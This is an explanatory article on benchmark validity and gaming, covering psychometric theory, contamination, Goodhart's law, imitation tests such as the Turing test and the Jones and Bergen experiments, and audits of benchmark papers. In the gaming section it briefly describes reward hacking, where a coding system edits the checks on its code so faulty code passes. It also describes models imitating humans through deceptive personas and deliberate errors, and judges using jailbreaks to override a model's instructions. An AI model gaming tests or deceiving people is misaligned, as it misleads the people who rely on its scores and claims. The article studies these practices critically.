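# Gaming and validity of benchmarks used to judge machine capability

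## What a benchmark score claims, and what would justify it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two examples are ImageNet, which consists of photographs whose contents a system has to name, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) counts engineers, regulators and journalists among the people who rely on them. Most of these readers use the scores as evidence of whether the machine can reason, write software or diagnose an illness. The study of benchmark validity concerns how good that evidence is. Gaming, which means raising a score by methods that do not raise the capability to match, is one of the main things that can weaken it.

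*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a contest format for speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data and a neutral scorer. In both cases the test resembled the job somebody wanted done. Later benchmarks are often named after a broad ability instead, such as language understanding.

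Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community takes to represent some task or set of abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) builds on that definition and separates four parts: a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score about the model's reasoning. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning a capability that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

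### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of people long before computer scientists faced it with tests of machines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. To justify reporting that correlation, a researcher only has to describe the sample and the conditions. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because other interpretations are possible. X might measure academic aspiration, for example, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct rather than one of these alternatives.

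Cronbach and Meehl expected evidence to establish a test's validity only as a matter of degree. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, the same arithmetic gives a tentative lower bound of 36% for creativity's share. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation, and more studies would narrow the range.

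Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same score on a hundred questions can be good evidence of factual recall but poor evidence of clinical judgement.

The overall judgement of validity draws on several kinds of evidence. Content validity is how well the items, meaning the individual questions or tasks, cover the whole construct. AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that suit hand arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark of AIME problems would not predict how a language model copes with larger numbers. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct, so models that do well on one set of medical questions should do well on a set by different writers. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of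 different constructs. If a medical score followed trivia scores as closely as it followed other medical scores, there would be little reason to call it medical. Psychologists check convergent and discriminant validity together with a design called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test, as when a coding score forecasts how many of a model's patches a software project's maintainers accept.

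A test can fail by leaving out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It can also fail by rewarding or penalising something else, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. A reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage, and a science test is too hard for a pupil who knows the science but struggles with the language of the questions. Similarly, a model may score too high because it has met the questions before, or too low because it gave the right answer in the wrong format. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. If a model can search the web during a medical test, the search tool inflates a score meant to measure what the model knows, but it is a proper part of a score meant to measure what a product with web access can do.

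None of this is the same as reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is perfectly reliable. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, start from the textbook model in psychometrics, where an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages to zero. They argue that AI systems break this model, because much of their error is systematic, and they propose for each item i

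φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the effect of how the question is worded, r(h) the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model's output contains, and g(c) the effect of context such as standing instructions. Repetition shrinks only ε. If every run uses the same wording and the same settings, a thousand runs will produce a very stable number with the same bias in it.

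Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is more hopeful, reasoning that by the law of large numbers, combining many flawed benchmarks of one capability should give a better estimate. This works to the extent that the benchmarks' flaws are independent. It would not help if the answers to all the benchmarks were on the same web pages that developers used for training.

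### From an exam score to the care of patients

In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, the psychometrician Michael Kane treats the validity of a professional exam as the plausibility of a chain of inferences from a candidate's answers to a conclusion about readiness for practice. Anyone who wants to use the score has to write out the chain and look for flaws in it. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation from the items to the whole domain of the test, extrapolation to real-world performance, and implications, meaning the decision that follows.

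Suppose that a language model scores 90% on 100 medical licensing questions. People may take that result to support any of these claims:

1. The model answered 90 of these 100 questions correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of all such questions correctly.
3. It has the medical knowledge that the questions are about.
4. It can diagnose patients.
5. It can look after patients safely.

Even the bare count depends on a correct answer key and on a marking program that reads the model's answers properly. The move from 100 questions to all such questions is a matter of sampling, and here statistics gives an exact answer. If the questions are a random sample from a defined pool, the standard error of the score is

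√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range from 84% to 96%.

The formula assumes that the 100 questions are no easier for this model than the rest of the pool. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks that assumption, and the calculation does not reveal it. If the model has memorised 50 of the questions and would get 80% of unfamiliar ones right, its expected score is 50 + 40 = 90. For that score, the formula gives a range from 84% to 96%, which excludes the figure that matters, 80%.

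With 10,000 questions, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points. This would not add support for the claims about knowledge, diagnosis and safety, because the standard error is calculated only from the proportion of correct answers and the number of questions, not from any data about patients.

Someone could at least define the pool of questions for a licensing exam. Raji and colleagues object that benchmarks of "general" abilities have no such pool. Nobody has a list of everything that language understanding includes, so developers assemble whatever tasks are available, and they argue that no dataset built this way can represent a general capability. This seems too strong. Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for cases where neither a pool of content nor an outside criterion is adequate. Their example is Binet's intelligence scale, which first gained credibility because children's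 scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgement. As other findings accumulated, psychologists came to trust the scale more than the teachers. A general benchmark could earn trust the same way, but someone has to gather the evidence, and Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in only 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed.

Inferring medical knowledge from correct answers requires ruling out other ways of getting them right. The wording of the options might give away the correct one, or the model might match a stock phrase to its usual diagnosis. It would help to reword the questions, remove the options, and compare the score with scores on other medical tests and on non-medical ones. Coverage also needs checking, since a model can be strong in cardiology and weak in children's medicine.

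Diagnosing a patient takes more than answering questions about diagnosis. A written case supplies the relevant facts, while a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and has to notice what the patient leaves out. Kane acknowledges that written exams test only fragments of professional work. For example, a trial can last months, while an exam question about it takes a minute. Evidence of diagnostic skill would have to come from many whole consultations, because people's performance varies from case to case, even when the cases are similar. Kane cites the US National Board of Medical Examiners, which spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside examination for medical students. When two observers each rated the same student in a different situation, their agreement was no better than chance. Good performance on a handful of cases is therefore weak evidence of a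 student's skill, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as stronger evidence for a machine.

Safe care is a further claim, and the natural evidence for it is what happens to patients, some of which exists for human doctors. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues found that higher scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination went with lower mortality among hospital patients with several high-risk illnesses. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* describes an earlier American study, by Norcini and colleagues in 2014, which linked poor scores by graduates of foreign medical schools to higher mortality among their patients a decade later. Both findings are associations, since nobody can assign exam scores to doctors at random. The doctors had also all been through medical school,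 so they had a great deal in common whatever their scores. A language model with the same score lacks that background, so these findings give little reason to expect the association to hold for models.

Licensing bodies do not conclude from a high exam score alone that someone can practice well, although enthusiasts for machine scores would like to draw that conclusion about machines. Kane describes the skills in a licensing exam as necessary but not sufficient for good practice. He writes that knowing contract law does not make someone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who is ignorant of it puts clients at risk. The exam exists to catch people who lack the basics, so a low score is fairly good grounds for keeping someone out. A high score was never meant to be enough to let someone in, and candidates also need years of education and a character check, which cover some of what a written test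 cannot.

It is easier to check whether an exam predicts good practice when the candidates are machines. Licensing boards can hardly check this for people, because the candidates who fail never get to practise, but researchers can run a low-scoring model and a high-scoring model on the same simulated patients and see whether the high-scoring one does better.

Psychometricians disagree about whether validity covers the decision to use a test. Messick includes the social consequences of using a score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. On either view, a hospital with good evidence of a model's medical knowledge still has to decide separately whether to use it in patient care.

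### Gaming, and what pressure does to a score

Cronbach and Meehl describe an early test for gaming, which they credit to the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and their schoolwork also improves, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it has little validity. Likewise, a developer or an AI system games a benchmark when it raises the score without a matching rise in capability.

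Contamination can be a form of gaming or an accident, since developers train on huge collections of text from the web, where benchmark questions often circulate. Branford and Kraft add a less obvious practice, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test items without copying any. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits the scoring rule or the test environment instead of doing the intended task, as when a programming system edits the checks on its code so that faulty code passes. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A better harness can really improve a product, but a developer who tunes one to a single benchmark and then credits the score to the model has gamed the comparison.

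Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart had monetary policy in mind when he formulated Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included school achievement tests.

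A simple model shows why this happens. Write

S = C + B

where S is the score, C is the part of it that the capability earns, and B is the part that comes from anything else, such as familiarity with the questions or a harness tuned to them. Suppose that a point of C costs a developer four weeks of work and a point of B costs one week. Twenty weeks will then buy 5 points of capability or 20 points of something else, and a developer whose customers look only at S has every reason to buy the 20.

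The effect on comparisons depends on how much B varies between models. Suppose that across a group of models C has a standard deviation of 10 points, B has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Capability then accounts for 100/(100 + 4), or 96%, of the variance in scores, and a model that scores 10 points above the mean has an expected capability 9.6 points above the mean. Now suppose buyers start choosing models by score, and some developers work on B much harder than others, until its standard deviation is also 10. Buyers who pick the top scorer are then partly selecting for work on B, because capability accounts for only half of the variance and the same 10-point lead corresponds to an expected lead of only 5 points in capability.

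Under this model, the laws have less force in some cases. If every developer gains the same amount of B, the ranking is unaffected and only the level of the scores is misleading, which still matters to anyone who takes 90% to mean fitness for medical work. If B becomes harder to gain, for example because the test's owners withhold some items from developers until the day of the test, effort shifts back towards C. Pressure to raise a score also usually increases both B and C, so evidence that developers game a benchmark doesn't rule out real progress on the capability.

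How large B is in practice, and how far the chain from a score to a claim holds, are empirical questions, and different studies can answer different parts of them. Experiments in which people converse with a hidden machine show whether it can pass for human, but not what else follows from that. Audits of published tests can show whether the items cover the construct and whether the answer key is right. Changing the questions or the testing conditions shows whether a score depends on things that should make no difference. Statistical comparison across many models can show whether tests with different names measure different abilities, and studies that give doctors and machines the same cases compare the machine's diagnoses with a human standard. The conduct of developers and of the systems themselves is evidence about B. Only trials outside the test can show whether a higher score brings the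 result people wanted it for.

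## Imitation tests with human judges

In an imitation test, a person exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is a human or a machine. The idea is older than the benchmarks described above. The test has no fixed items because each judge makes up the questions. The British mathematician Alan Turing set out the best-known version, now called the Turing test, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

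### Turing's game

Turing started from a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, by typewritten message to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

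Turing gave two reasons for replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. First, if the meaning of "think" depended on how people ordinarily use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd. Second, typed conversation separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. The machine isn't penalized for lacking a face or voice, and the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

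By Turing's criterion, a machine does well if the interrogator errs as often as when a man is pretending. He set no percentage as a pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure people often quote comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. A machine could fulfill this prediction and still do worse than the man, for example if it fooled interrogators 30% of the time and men fooled them half the time.

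Turing expected critics to say that a machine could produce the right words without understanding them. He replied that people face the same uncertainty about one another, and that oral examiners handle it by following up each answer to find out whether the candidate understands the subject or has learnt it by rote. He imagined questioning a machine in this way about a sonnet it had written, for example by asking why it had compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He thought that if the machine kept giving good answers, it would be hard to dismiss them as a simple trick.

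Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose the game for that reason. Losing would therefore not be good evidence that a machine can't think, though winning could be evidence that it can. He may not have meant the game as a practical test. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports his student Robin Gandy's recollection that Turing wrote his paper quickly, as propaganda for the new field of computing.

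### Objections to the game

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, compare the imitation game to an experiment designed to detect nothing, a mistake that psychology students learn to avoid. A machine passes when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but this may be because there is none or because the judge asked the wrong questions. Turing specified almost nothing about who the judge should be, although a knowledgeable judge is harder to fool. Experimenters can partly address this problem by including a crude program as a control. Judges who catch it were paying attention and could notice large differences, but they might still miss small ones, so a pass always depends on the kind of judge.

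Hayes and Ford also object that the game rewards deception. A machine has to hide any ability that people lack and defend itself against suspicion, so a designer who wants to win would build an "artificial con artist". Turing himself wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and his sample answer to 34957 + 70764 comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. The man in the original game has to deceive too, and deceiving an alert questioner takes some intelligence, but this only partly answers the objection, because faking typing errors is much easier than improving a program's reasoning. Hayes and Ford describe a contest winner that mistyped words on purpose and then backspaced to correct them at human speed.

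In *Peeking behind the screen*, the cognitive scientist Robert French argues that the test is too hard to be useful. He claims that if judges administered it rigorously, only something with a human body and a human life behind it could pass. His earlier paper *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) suggests how they might do so. Before the test, the judge polls ordinary people on questions such as how good an invented word would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. The answers depend on a lifetime of half-conscious associations, so a machine without them would give unusual ratings and could fail even if it were highly intelligent. But French was writing before developers trained programs on a large share of what people have written, and that text carries many of the same associations. Experiments could partly answer how far it can substitute for a human life.

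In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that passing an imitation test does not prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way as the one it is having, and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers could, just by looking up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

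Nobody could build such a table. If a judge types 40 words in all, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are

1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

possible sequences, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one sequence in 10²⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain. The table is therefore a good objection to defining intelligence as the ability to pass, but a weaker one to treating a pass as evidence. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, attributes this more modest reading to the philosopher James Moor, who regarded the game as a way of gathering evidence for an inductive argument. It is also closer to how Cronbach and Meehl thought about tests of people. A partial table is a more realistic worry, since judges tend to ask similar things and a program can have stock replies ready for them.

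### Early programs and the allowances judges made

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by detecting keywords and repeating the user's sentences with the pronouns changed. Some users still attributed understanding to it, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. In 1972 he and his colleagues tested it in what Shieber describes as perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject, so when PARRY failed to understand something, its reply could pass as a symptom, even to experts. Weizenbaum responded with a parody in which he announced a model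 of an autistic patient that never replied and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

The first Loebner Prize contest took place in Boston in November 1991, with ten judges and six programs. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human under open questioning, so they restricted each conversation to one topic and barred the judges from using "trickery or guile". They had recruited four human participants, but equipment failures left only two. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes.

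Five of the ten judges took Joseph Weintraub's program for a person. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so even its nonsense fitted the topic. Shieber, who had served as a referee, calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", meaning that the programmer chooses a character whose normal behaviour excuses the program's failures. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, then made a second suggestion, but the rules allowed neither. Two judges also took Colby's new program for a person, and one was fooled by a simulated seven-year-old, which brought the total to 8 mistaken verdicts out of 60.

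The scoring may have caused a couple of those errors. Judges had to rank all eight participants and label at least two of them human. With only two people left in the contest, a judge who wrongly labeled one of them a program had to label a program human.

Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human answering questions on Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about him. The judges compared each participant with their idea of what people and computers are like, and an unusually well-informed person did not match their idea of people.

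In 2014, at an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its ignorance to his age and its odd English to his nationality. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges, but Turing had offered that figure as a prediction, not a pass mark.

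### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing, made it unnecessary to restrict the topic. In a public online game in 2023, players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model. According to *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million people played, and they identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a machine. In later experiments with one partner at a time, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and its GPT-4o in 77%.

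These percentages are hard to interpret, because a judge who sees one partner at a time may tend to say "human". Turing's format has two partners, exactly one of them human, so this tendency doesn't help the machine. The judge can also compare the two directly. In earlier trials of that format with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported a different result in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In May 2026, the journal PNAS published a fuller version with an additional, longer experiment, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 284 people, of whom 126 were psychology undergraduates and 158 were workers from Prolific,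 a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which witness was human. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that judges could not identify it by its speed. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

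The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also included recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA served as baselines. The win rate in the table is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

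| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who cannot tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A pass in this sense is a failure to reject chance, which is the kind of result that Hayes and Ford warned about, and it is easier to get from a small experiment. With 108 games, about the number that LLaMa played with a persona against undergraduates, the standard error is

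√(0.5 × 0.5 / 108) = 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. On a one-sided test at the 5% level, anything above about 42% would count as a pass. With 1,000 games the threshold would be about 47%. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which is 42%, and this was not significantly below chance. At the same win rate over four times as many games, it would have failed clearly.

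ELIZA was included to check that the judges weren't just guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won 23%, significantly less than half in both groups. The judges could therefore tell a person from at least one machine under these conditions. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in 73% of games, significantly more often than chance in both groups. This result depends less on the ELIZA check, because guessing moves a win rate towards 50% and cannot raise it to 73%.

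Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitator, so the PNAS version includes a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. This experiment had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and played the same persona. GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games, LLaMa won 55.6% and ELIZA won 16.8%. Both language models passed, and GPT-5's advantage over the human witnesses was borderline statistically significant.

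The drop in win rate among Prolific workers, from 76% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5, could come from the extra time or from the change of model. LLaMa better shows the effect of time because the same model played with the same persona in both experiments. Its win rate with Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance, but it would also fit with longer questioning helping judges a little. None of the games lasted close to an hour, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as a next step.

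### What the persona prompt contributed

Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its win rate, from 36% to 73%. The prompt made the model more convincing but did not improve its mathematics or reasoning, so a large part of the score depends on something other than intelligence. GPT-4o, one of the two baselines, also had a win rate no better than that of the other, ELIZA, though a measure of intelligence should distinguish a model that can write working computer programs and summarise a legal document from a program that rearranges sentences.

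Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by admitting it was an AI. A developer could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. These points are fair if the claim is about what a system can do when set up well. The researchers chose the persona and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so the results describe the best combination they found. They measured the final win rates in new games, so this selection should not have inflated the numbers much.

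It is less clear whether the persona is another case of PARRY's finesse. A shy nineteen-year-old who types short, slangy messages has an excuse for not knowing things, much as Eugene Goostman did. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can make a machine lose but cannot be enough for it to win, because it has to seem more human than a real person in every game. This reply works against the excuses earlier programs relied on, since an evasive program would look bad beside someone who answered properly. It works less well if judges use style to choose between two sensible answers, because the slang could then decide the game, and the human witnesses were not told to use any. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model if given the same prompt.

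### What judges ask, and what works

The judges rarely conducted the oral examination Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%).

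Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as by telling it to ignore them. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models' training text contains so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that models can easily imitate how people talk about these topics. This counts against French's claim that a machine would need to have lived a human life to pass the test, at least when the judges are ordinary people who haven't prepared.

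Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something they thought any AI would know. Judges in 1991 had used similar reasoning about Cynthia Clay and been wrong. The reasoning was more reliable by 2025, because language models know far more than most people do. Expectations about AI also partly explain the mistakes about ELIZA in the recent experiments. Some judges thought it was human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of a modern AI.

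Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, looked at the same issue in Finnish. They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each judge sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers side by side, and made a provisional choice before asking another question. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

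With so few games, the final verdicts alone don't rule out that the judges could have been right about two-thirds of the time. The 178 provisional choices give a more precise estimate. Of these, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, so the judges could have had at most a small advantage.

In 23 rounds these judges cited colloquial language as a sign that a witness was human, and they were right in only 2. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier experiments of this type, where people imitated members of another social group. In the Finnish games, judges did slightly better than chance when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. Here too, the model seems to have won a good number of rounds because of a stylistic cue, which weakens the argument that tricks of style cannot be enough.

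In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of his own results that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish experiment also bears on this point, because Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write the role prompt itself. It recommended incomplete sentences, occasional forgetfulness and no lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model. At least one newer model can therefore produce an adequate persona on request, though it might have been drawing on published accounts of earlier tests. The experiment had no comparison condition without the persona, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

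### Would experts do better?

Shieber reports that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people in the 1991 Loebner competition, and that the organisers had deliberately chosen judges without such expertise. There is less evidence that expertise helps judges detect current models. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship between a judge's accuracy and their knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots. But the participants were ordinary people who described their own knowledge, and using a chatbot every day is not necessarily practice at detecting one. Jones and Bergen leave to future work trials with specialists in AI or psychology, and trials that pay judges for accuracy or let them practise with feedback.

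Knowledge of a particular way of life may help judges more than general familiarity with AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 trial among rock climbers in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training. The San Diego undergraduates were also better judges than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life. Still, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and participants sometimes mistook the models for people.

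### What a pass supports

The best-supported conclusion is that people like the participants often cannot tell certain models, given suitable instructions, from a person in a short written conversation. This matters in its own right to anyone worried about fraud or manipulation, because the test closely resembles the conversations in which they could occur. The test probably understates the risk in one respect, because the judges knew that one of their partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, whereas someone chatting with a stranger online usually isn't looking for one.

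A pass is much weaker evidence of intelligence. Conversing sensibly about whatever a stranger brings up does require considerable ability with language, which no program had in 1991. But the win rates depended heavily on manner, and the judges seldom tested reasoning. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence seemed likely to give it away, so a test of humanlikeness could be taken for a test of intelligence. Machines now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and a model has to hide this to pass as human. Even "humanlikeness" may overstate what the test measures, since judges compare each witness with their own idea of a human. That would explain how a machine could be judged human more often than real people are.

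Those who still defend the test value it because judges can invent new questions and probe any weakness that appears, whereas most benchmarks use fixed questions that a model may have seen in training. Jones and Bergen therefore see the test as a complement to benchmarks. But the advantage depends on judges using it, and most of the judges in their study made small talk. Segersven and Henttonen defend a different use, running the same game in many languages and communities to see where a model can pass as a member and which clues people wrongly trust.

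Researchers who want to measure something other than humanlikeness have usually changed the judge's task. The Winograd schema challenge, for instance, replaced the conversation with set questions about what a pronoun refers to. Others kept identities hidden but asked judges to rate the quality of the work, as specialists did in the blinded evaluation of MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics.

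## Reviews and audits of published benchmarks

Because most benchmarks have fixed items and a fixed answer key, other people can inspect both. Some reviewers read developers' papers on their benchmarks and check whether they defined what the test is meant to measure and gave reasons to trust it. Auditors check the items for mistakes.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the main conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522, and human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

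| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of a similar construct | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
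| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A definition did not always settle what a benchmark measured. The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, because researchers define constructs such as harmlessness in different ways. The reviewers set a low bar for evidence of validity, accepting, for example, a developer's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier tests did. Only about a third of the papers compared the benchmark with others of its kind, which is the usual check on convergent validity. The scarcity of statistics is a more basic problem. In the earlier example of 100 licensing questions, the standard error was 3 points, so a rival's score of 92% would be little evidence that it was better than the model that scored 90%.

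One expert did the reading for most papers. For a random sample of 46, a second expert repeated the work, and the average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524. This statistic is

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. It equals 0 if they agree only as often as random answers would, and 1 if they always agree. On a question with three possible answers, 0.524 means agreement in 68% of cases. That is moderate, and a figure such as 53.4% could easily be several points off. It would take a much larger error to turn 16.0% into a majority.

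Reading a paper also shows only what its authors reported. A team may have had specialists check every item without saying so, and a benchmark with a well-argued paper can still have a faulty answer key. Because Bean and colleagues searched conference proceedings, they missed benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Developers should define the construct, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the test is valid. The reviewers apply this list to GSM8K and conclude that it is generally a valid measure of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning, partly because the word problems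 also test reading comprehension.

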